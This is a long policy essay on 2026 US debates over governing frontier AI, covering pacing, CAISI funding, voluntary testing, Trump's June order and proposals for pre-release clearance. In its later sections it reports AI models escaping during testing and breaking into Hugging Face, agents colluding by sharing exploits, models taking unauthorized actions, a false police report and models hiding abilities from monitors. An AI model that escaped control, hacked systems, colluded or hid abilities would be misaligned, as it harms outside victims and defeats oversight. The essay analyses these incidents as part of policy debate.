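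METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, did something close to this exercise at Anthropic in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR also estimated that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. In the example above, the range would mean 13 to 30 points a year, with the best estimate exactly at the threshold.

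People who read the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded that it already had. A government rule would need to specify who decides in such a case, and whether to act on the best estimate or wait for greater certainty. Waiting could mean acting after progress has become even faster.

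Under the institute's plan, crossing a threshold would lead officials to consider moving researchers and computing power into safety work, defenses against AI-enabled attacks, or new products and services for customers. It would not halt research. Fist and colleagues want government to encourage this shift and the guidelines to explain how developers would stay in business. They do not argue that automation already justifies the shift or ask anyone to commit to it in advance.

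In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter version. Developers would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable.

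Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can do both because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which China would need years to match. The American lead in research is only a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports pacing but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

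These different policies are all called "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one. This supports the institute's request for guidelines. It also means there was still no agreed response in November, when a leading developer was at or near its own threshold.

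### Where the two camps overlap

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has different politics but makes many of the same proposals. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* opens by describing the failure to foresee today's electricity shortage. Researchers had published the trends linking computing power to AI progress by about 2020, and the institute believes a small office following them could have predicted the shortage years in advance.

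Pay is one reason the government had no such office. Most federal technical staff cannot earn more than $195,200 in salary, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000. The institute wants faster hiring, higher pay for some specialists and a reserve of private-sector engineers who would work for the government up to 130 days a year.

The government is also short of computing power. In 2025 the military's Central Command acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer knew of no one else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Commercial data centers were using tens or hundreds of thousands of H100s. The institute proposes secure government facilities with the equivalent of at least 100,000 H100s.

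| Measure | Buchanan and Collins | Fist and colleagues | America First Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen CAISI | Yes, with no figure | At least $84 million a year | $50–100 million a year |
| Hire AI experts | Yes | Yes, mainly at CAISI | Yes, across government |
| Get information from developers | Voluntary testing and briefings | Some legal duties to disclose | Voluntary, confidential reports |
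| Protect developers from spies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build secure computing facilities | No | Yes, starting with a prototype | Yes, at commercial scale |

The proposals agree, though not entirely independently, since Fist and colleagues cite the America First figure to support their own budget for CAISI. The proposals also agree much more firmly on what government should buy than on what developers should have to do.

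In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers take a middle position on that second question. They would keep information-sharing voluntary for now, but they expect developers to share less as they have more to lose from openness. They therefore want the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case the voluntary system fails.

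The CNAS paper pays more attention than the others to what happens after something goes wrong. It calls for officials, companies and nonprofits to rehearse AI emergencies together, and for a formal review after each real incident. It also proposes a working group on AI and national security that would report regularly to Congress. As a warning, it cites nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set the industry back for decades. It argues that a prepared government would be less likely to panic and impose crude restrictions.

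RAND, a research organization with long experience in defense, makes the broadest argument for preparation. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND's 2026 strategy, Freedom of Action, begins from five unknowns: how close serious danger is, whether people can live safely alongside far more capable AI, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments could suppress dangerous projects.

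The best policy depends on the answers. Buying time is worth more if danger is near, for example, and a treaty is little use if countries cannot cooperate. RAND considers seven strategies, ranging from market-led acceleration to a global moratorium, with hardened settlements for survivors as a last resort. Since nobody can yet choose among them with confidence, it recommends spending now on safety research, monitoring, verification tools and emergency plans to keep these options open. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees, and compares current American policy to improving a car's engine while neglecting its brakes.

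RAND researchers had worked toward this position in earlier papers. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compared six strategies and ended with "no-regret steps." *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended greater resilience rather than trying to win or slow the race to advanced AI.

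### Are these steps low-regret?

A low-regret measure is one that officials would still be glad to have taken if the danger proved smaller than they feared. Funding CAISI easily meets that standard because $84 million is little compared with private spending on AI. Egan and colleagues report that four technology companies expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, which is more than 3,000 times that amount. Patching critical software and detecting new pathogens early would be useful even if AI stopped advancing.

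Other items among the 23 are harder to call "low-regret". The institute would limit individual states' power to block transmission lines, which has drawbacks for people who live near the lines. It would also give analysts across several agencies access to all the government's raw intelligence on Chinese technology, which would increase the damage one leaker could do. Such measures can still meet the institute's third condition, which requires either low costs or clear benefits. Supporters can reasonably call them worthwhile, but the "low-regret" label makes them sound less contentious than they are.

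The verification consortium falls in between. If no government ever wants an agreement on AI, much of its work will go unused. The institute argues that companies could still use the consortium's tools to prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology data out of training. It would also be much better to spend a few years on research than to discover during a crisis that nobody could check whether a promise was being kept.

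The time it takes to build capacity is the more serious drawback. CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees when the America First paper appeared, and the Institute for Progress wants it to have 184. If hiring them took two years, and the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the new staff would face models able to handle tasks about 11 times as long as when hiring began. Building capacity is low-regret if officials take other precautions at the same time, but they could greatly regret using it as a reason to postpone those precautions.

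Fist and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by asking Congress for reporting duties and whistleblower protections at the same time as more staff. The CNAS contingency plan also helps, since officials could act faster with a draft already in hand. But neither proposal specifies when officials should stop preparing and start restricting AI, and RAND's preference for keeping options open could make it easier to delay that decision.

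### The risks of dependence and misuse

A government that relies on AI for intelligence, cyber operations and everyday administration might hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it. Buchanan and Collins would make the security agencies major customers of those companies. The America First Policy Institute would go further and have CAISI act as industry's "front door" to government, promote AI use and oppose foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act. CAISI would also test the companies' models for danger, and its staff could find it awkward to report a result that delayed a product.

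Buchanan and Collins have a good reply, which is that officials who don't understand AI also regulate it less effectively. Officials who work with the models can learn how reliably they follow instructions and whether they help attackers more than defenders. A government that buys a lot of AI can also demand better security from the companies that sell it.

Some evidence suggests that using AI makes agencies more careful. The America First paper reports that several agencies have delayed or abandoned plans for AI agents, which can browse the web and act with little supervision, because an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an ordinary email. But these agencies were still deciding whether to adopt the technology. An agency that could no longer do its work without AI would find it harder to refuse, and none of the papers offers much beyond good intentions to address that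 problem.

Each party also has reason to worry about how the other would use a stronger CAISI. The America First Policy Institute fears that a later administration would redirect it to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. It cites Biden's 2024 memorandum, which included discrimination and bias among the subjects for voluntary safety tests. It proposes a law that would limit CAISI to national security and objective measurement and bar it from DEI work, although it acknowledges that CAISI has never done any.

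A law of that kind would reassure only one side. The America First paper also praises the Trump administration for changing federal purchasing rules to exclude "ideologically biased" AI products, a change many Democrats would regard as political interference with the technology. Buchanan and Collins worry more about surveillance, which a ban on DEI work would not prevent. A charter would probably have to restrain both parties to last through changes of government.

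Fist and colleagues generally prefer publication to confidential reporting, so that outsiders can check what companies and officials claim. Publication is a sensible protection against misuse of the civilian measures, but it does little to prevent misuse of their intelligence proposals, which would expand secret intelligence gathering on Chinese developers and secret operations against spies.

### What the government has carried out

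Progress on these proposals has been uneven, and is clearest on the recommended talks with China. The administration was already planning a dialogue on AI risk when the Institute for Progress published its list, and in September 2026 Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to one. The institute wanted the talks to produce shared guidelines on automated research and preparations for verification, which would take much longer.

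METR's investigation at Anthropic partly fulfilled the first recommendation, that developers publish more about automated research, although the public version contained redactions. The second depends on Congress, where bills on safety reporting, incidents and whistleblowers were still pending in August. Members had introduced the whistleblower bill in May 2025, six months before the CNAS authors asked Congress to pass such a law.

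In September 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule to make the reporting duty under Biden's 2023 order permanent, but it did not complete the rule before Trump revoked the order.

The Trump administration announced a Tech Force in December 2025 to bring 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for one or two years, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to put the program into law and pay a third of the salaries. It reports that CAISI had received only $30 million since its founding and had no regular annual funding, while Britain had committed more than $330 million to its institute.

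## The case for voluntary cooperation with developers

Because CAISI is so small, frontier developers will know far more than officials about their own models for some time. President Trump and several of his advisers conclude that the government should work through the companies instead of writing rules for them. They would reach agreements on testing and security, prosecute people who misuse AI, and leave most other decisions to the developers.

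David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first AI czar and still advises him. Sriram Krishnan, another investor, joined the White House as an AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios hired Ball at OSTP. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares their dislike of heavy regulation but is open to a modest law.

### Why hold off on new rules

Supporters expect rules written today to fit later technology poorly. Biden's 2023 order, for example, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Less than a year later, OpenAI released a model that improved partly by computing for longer before answering, which a training threshold does not capture. A president can revise an order quickly, but a statute may stand for decades. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a House task force's AI recommendations, then less than two years old, were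 already obsolete, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

This objection works best against technical thresholds. A law that lets an auditor check a developer's safety claims would need revision much less often.

Rules also impose fixed costs, which burden small companies most. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. But Congress could exempt small developers, as Ball's draft statute does, and one chief executive estimated that Biden's reporting requirement took very little staff time.

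The advisers' third worry is delay. Krishnan has measured success against China by market share, meaning the share of the world's AI that runs on American chips and models. If American developers are six months ahead, a 90-day wait before each release would use up half of that lead. A developer could train its next model while officials test the last one, but it would lose sales during the wait, so the delay matters more by Krishnan's measure than it would in a pure research race.

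Finally, the advisers think existing law already covers the real threats. Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not the culprit uses AI. Kratsios has preferred this approach since Trump's first term, when he was the country's chief technology officer and the White House told agencies to weigh the effect on innovation before regulating AI. Trump put it more bluntly after meeting AI executives in September. He expected people to put frontier models to good use and said of those who did not, "we are going to nab them." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA for the job.

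Prosecution can deter fraudsters, but it comes too late to stop an engineered pandemic. It is also hard to apply when nobody told the model to commit the crime. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law because its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defense. If the courts accept that defense, existing law will have a large gap.

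Cato's position leaves more room for Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written ten days after the midterm elections, Londono (2026) observed that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto. He sees an opening for a light law that addresses the core concerns, which someone who accepts most of the case against heavy regulation could still support.

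### The testing agreements

CAISI renegotiated OpenAI's and Anthropic's Biden-era voluntary testing agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. After Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, five companies were taking part, but Meta was not.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, some of it in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because an ordinary model may refuse to write an attack program, and the refusal does not show whether it could write one for someone who got around the safeguards.

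A company takes some risk in handing over an unprotected model, and it may do so more readily for a partner than for a regulator that could use the results against it. This is probably the best argument for keeping testing voluntary, but it is not conclusive, since drug companies give regulators damaging data because the law requires it. The weakness of the voluntary approach is that companies may not act on the results, since NIST describes product improvements after testing as voluntary too.

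### What the June order says

Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May 2026 but postponed the ceremony. He was concerned that the policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). An anonymous blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), attributes the decision to Sacks, who reportedly warned Trump about where even voluntary review could lead.

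He signed a revised version on June 2. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
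2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to organizations such as banks and utilities. News reports, including the one from PBS, often described them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and utilities on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

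The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found the same language in the May draft, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI." The draft allowed 90 days of access, three times as long as the final version. The disclaimer covers only that section and doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

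The order defines danger narrowly and would not cover a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. It also does not name CAISI, which has the testing agreements. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

Voluntary cooperation looks most convincing in the order's plan for a cybersecurity clearinghouse. Government and industry would work together to search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. Mythos had left maintainers with a large backlog of unpatched flaws, so defenders badly needed this coordination. Companies have good reason to join because they run the vulnerable software.

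Officials finished the testing framework in early August and presented it to leading developers at the White House, but declined to publish it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk. Flexible agreements seem to run into some of the same definition problems as statutes.

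The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House had denied being in the business of "picking winners and losers." Helping to choose who gets a powerful model first comes close to doing that, and the choice is hard to challenge because the rulebook is unpublished.

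### What Trump and Bessent said in the fall

On September 14, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Two weeks later, he and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined. Trump had just ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

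*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. The outside audit resembles what Buchanan and Ball asked for in May, but no law requires it and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

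Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other because "their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start," while Sacks, speaking as Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord allows that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

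On October 3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the officials in charge of the testing framework, criticized AI leaders for "alarmism without solutions" and said that the people at the labs must accept responsibility for the risks. When an interviewer raised executives' calls for regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down." Bessent also insisted on keeping the lead over China, but *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States planned to propose a system for warning Beijing of serious AI incidents.

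The next day Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Bessent and Vice President Vance are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

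On November 19 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation." Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation," which would mainly mean international rules. In both versions he then rejected "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so supporters of a strict American law have little reason for optimism even if the narrower wording is correct.

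Trump's tone had softened since September, but most of the policy changes came earlier. CAISI expanded its agreements in May, Trump signed the order in June, and officials finished the framework in August, all before he used the word "hoax." An accord without enforcement and a new task force followed in the fall. IANS noted that the pool report of the Shenzhen remarks identified no new executive action or legislative proposal. Washington was more willing to use compulsion abroad. A few days before the speech, it had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

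### What would count against this view

The order does not require developers to hand over their models, so an important developer's refusal to cooperate would be a clear failure. The absence of refusals is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Georgetown center where Buchanan once worked, says that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that she calls this arrangement "soft compliance."

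Some opponents of regulation share that concern. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" and seemed likely to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. If companies cooperate mainly because they fear retaliation, the advisers' voluntary approach is compulsory in practice and has no written limits.

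A serious attack using a model that government testers had examined and judged safe would also greatly weaken the advisers' case. The 2026 incidents were different because they happened during testing. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when AI agents working on security tasks for an evaluation began leaving one another notes and sharing partial exploits. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests. It had deliberately given the two American models in those tests internet access and turned off key safeguards.

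Supporters can fairly point out that the companies disclosed these incidents even though no federal law required it. But the June order offers the government access to a model only shortly before its planned release to partners, and a model can escape long before then. Better tests in the final 30 days before that release would not have prevented the OpenAI breach.

Trump's confidence in self-policing also depends on companies facing consequences for carelessness. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company was then reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the breach had not deterred investors. It did have some effect, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market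 listing until it could "make confident safety decisions."

Bessent's advice to slow down is a harder test of voluntary cooperation. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI all called in September for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. If all three say the work is moving too fast and none of them slows down, responsibility will not have been enough to change what they do.

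## The case for compulsory government review before release

Some of Trump's supporters and many of his critics think the government must be able to block the release of a dangerous model. They want clearance, a form of licensing in which a developer needs officials' approval before releasing one of its strongest models. A company can ignore the result of a voluntary test. An audit can confirm that a company described a dangerous model accurately and still leave the model on the market.

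### What the letters ask for

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, wrote to Trump on May 11, a week after Buchanan and Ball's article appeared. The group asked for tests before release, covering hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Until Congress created a dedicated agency, CAISI would at least advise on the tests, perhaps with help from the national laboratories.

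Review would depend on the developer's size. The group proposed to cover companies that had spent $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned $500 million a year from AI. It cited a 2025 paper by Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in support. A threshold based on the model alone may soon be out of date, because a system's abilities depend partly on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. But a start-up with a $20 million training budget would escape review even if its model were dangerous.

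A developer would need a "greenlight for release" to win federal contracts. Companies that failed the review would lose that business, Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, but they could still sell the model to everyone else. If a company earned $50 billion a year, including $500 million from federal contracts, ignoring the review would put 1% of its revenue at risk. The group also wants Congress to write the system into law and create an enforcement office that could fine companies.

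Humans First, a conservative group, sent Trump a stronger request that same week. More than 60 of his allies signed it, including his former strategist Steve Bannon and, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, around three dozen church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that they wanted an executive order requiring government approval as well as testing.

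Humans First would require review of AI systems because of the danger they pose, and its letter describes systems that can help design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The letter compares them to nuclear materials and aircraft, and says "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). A model that failed would presumably stay off the market, but news accounts of the letter mention no reviewing agency, numerical threshold or right of appeal. Aviation regulators certify aircraft against detailed standards that took decades to develop, while there is still no agreed limit on how much hacking ability an AI model may have.

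The White House did not take this advice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval, and the June order said it imposed no licensing requirement. Republican voters may be closer to Bannon's view. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cited a May poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, in which 79% of them supported government testing before release and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security. The second question assumes that the model is a threat, but deciding whether it is one would be the hard part of a review.

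On July 31 the consumer group Public Citizen and dozens of other organizations, many of them progressive, wrote to Congress about the Hugging Face break-in. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) says that an OpenAI model escaped through an unknown software flaw during internal testing and was active outside for about four days. OpenAI did not notice for a week. The letter asks Congress to investigate and to examine whether frontier AI needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. It doesn't specify who would review models, what would trigger a review, or what would happen if a model failed, so it supports binding rules more than it supports government review before release.

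A day earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had sent the administration a letter asking for more, including oversight of the release of models that pose serious risks. Brendan Steinhauser, the conservative activist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, signed both that letter and Bannon's, and his group signed Public Citizen's. The campaign has supporters in both parties' coalitions, but the same few people organize much of it.

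### What the bills would allow

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, requires developers to take part in the Energy Department's tests but sets no pass mark. Officials would have no power to reject a model, even after a terrible report, although Ball had called the bill a federal "veto point." Within 360 days the department would recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements.

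Ball's objection still has some force, because the department could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that month that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would hold.

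The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the government act after a model is in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9917. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut a system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

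In an emergency, the process would run as follows:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders a proportionate response, which can range from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and notifies users. Officials check that it has complied, and the secretary reports to Congress.
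4. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

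A covered incident can be unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. It can also be a model hiding an ability from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no harm results. The headline of Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that government could shut down AI "on a whim." The warning is too strong, because the response must be proportionate and a court can review it, but the definition is loose enough to make the worry reasonable.

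*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses two recent cases: the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's use of export law against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The bill's text fits neither case well. It excludes incidents during "structured testing," and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was testing its model when it escaped, although a lawyer could argue that the escape ended the test. The bill's emergency power requires an incident, but the concern in Anthropic's case was what the models could do.

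In August Lieu said the bill had to pass that year. It had not passed by mid-September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past Election Day. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

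The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that frontier AI development is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers public health or interferes with people's use of their property. They call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Two are having AI systems improve themselves and building AI that matches or surpasses people. The other three are releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, systems that could break into outsiders' computers, and systems that could escape their developers' control.

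Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports the nonprofits' claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They probably make this claim to meet the law's requirement.

Much of the evidence comes from AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. The past incidents it lists include a false report from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police.

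The incidents are probably better legal evidence than the forecasts, because they involve harm that a court can examine. But they more naturally support an order to contain models than a ban on building better ones. No court had ruled by mid-November.

Florida's request is closer to clearance than the nonprofits' ban, which would offer developers no way to earn approval. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Florida's motion was still pending in November.

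### How clearance differs from an audit

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Under Buchanan and Ball's proposal, an independent expert would check whether that figure was true. In a clearance system, an official would also have to decide whether the remaining 1% was acceptable, and could refuse to clear a dangerous model even if its developer had reported the figure honestly.

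| Proposal | Who decides | At what moment | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Ball's audits | Independent experts under government oversight | Not tied to a release | None specified |
| May 11 letter to Trump | Federal reviewers, with CAISI's advice | Before release | Loss of federal contracts |
| Humans First letter | Federal government | Before release | Refusal of approval |
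| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests but gives no verdict | Before release | Only if the developer does not take part |
| Senate talks | Federal government | Before release | Block, open to court challenge |
| Kill switch bill | Homeland security secretary | After an incident | Shutdown of a model in use |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | California judge | During development | Ban on more capable models |

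A late review would hold up a model that needs a license, but not one that can be released before its audit is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that falls between the two. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

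Congress could also combine the two approaches, with auditors collecting the evidence and officials deciding whether to allow the release.

### Objections and replies

Opponents fear that reviews would delay American developers but not their foreign rivals. Supporters reply that very few companies would face review. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and it thinks a government-run assessment could be faster than one that depends on a new industry of private assessors. If each developer released four major models a year and each review took 30 days, two teams could handle the work. But developers also improve scaffolding between major releases. If scaffolding can add dangerous abilities, as the May 11 letter implies, officials would have to review models much more often or allow some of those abilities to be released without review.

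Another objection is that officials do not know enough to judge the models. The May 11 letter proposes bringing in experts from leading AI companies, who know the technology best but would be judging their own employers or competitors. It therefore also proposes including independent researchers and academics. Outside experts can measure what a model does, but officials would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

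An administration could also use clearance to favor its friends. The May 11 letter suggests that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a dispute with the company, that the government publish its methods and findings, and that Congress's audit office inspect the program. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework, which officials had kept confidential. Openness would make favoritism easier to detect, but a court might need months to overturn an unfair refusal, and by then competitors could have released better models.

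Lieu's office answers part of this objection well. The government has already used an export law written for other purposes to force models off the market, so it has that power even without a shutdown law. A shutdown law would at least establish who may use the power and how a company can appeal.

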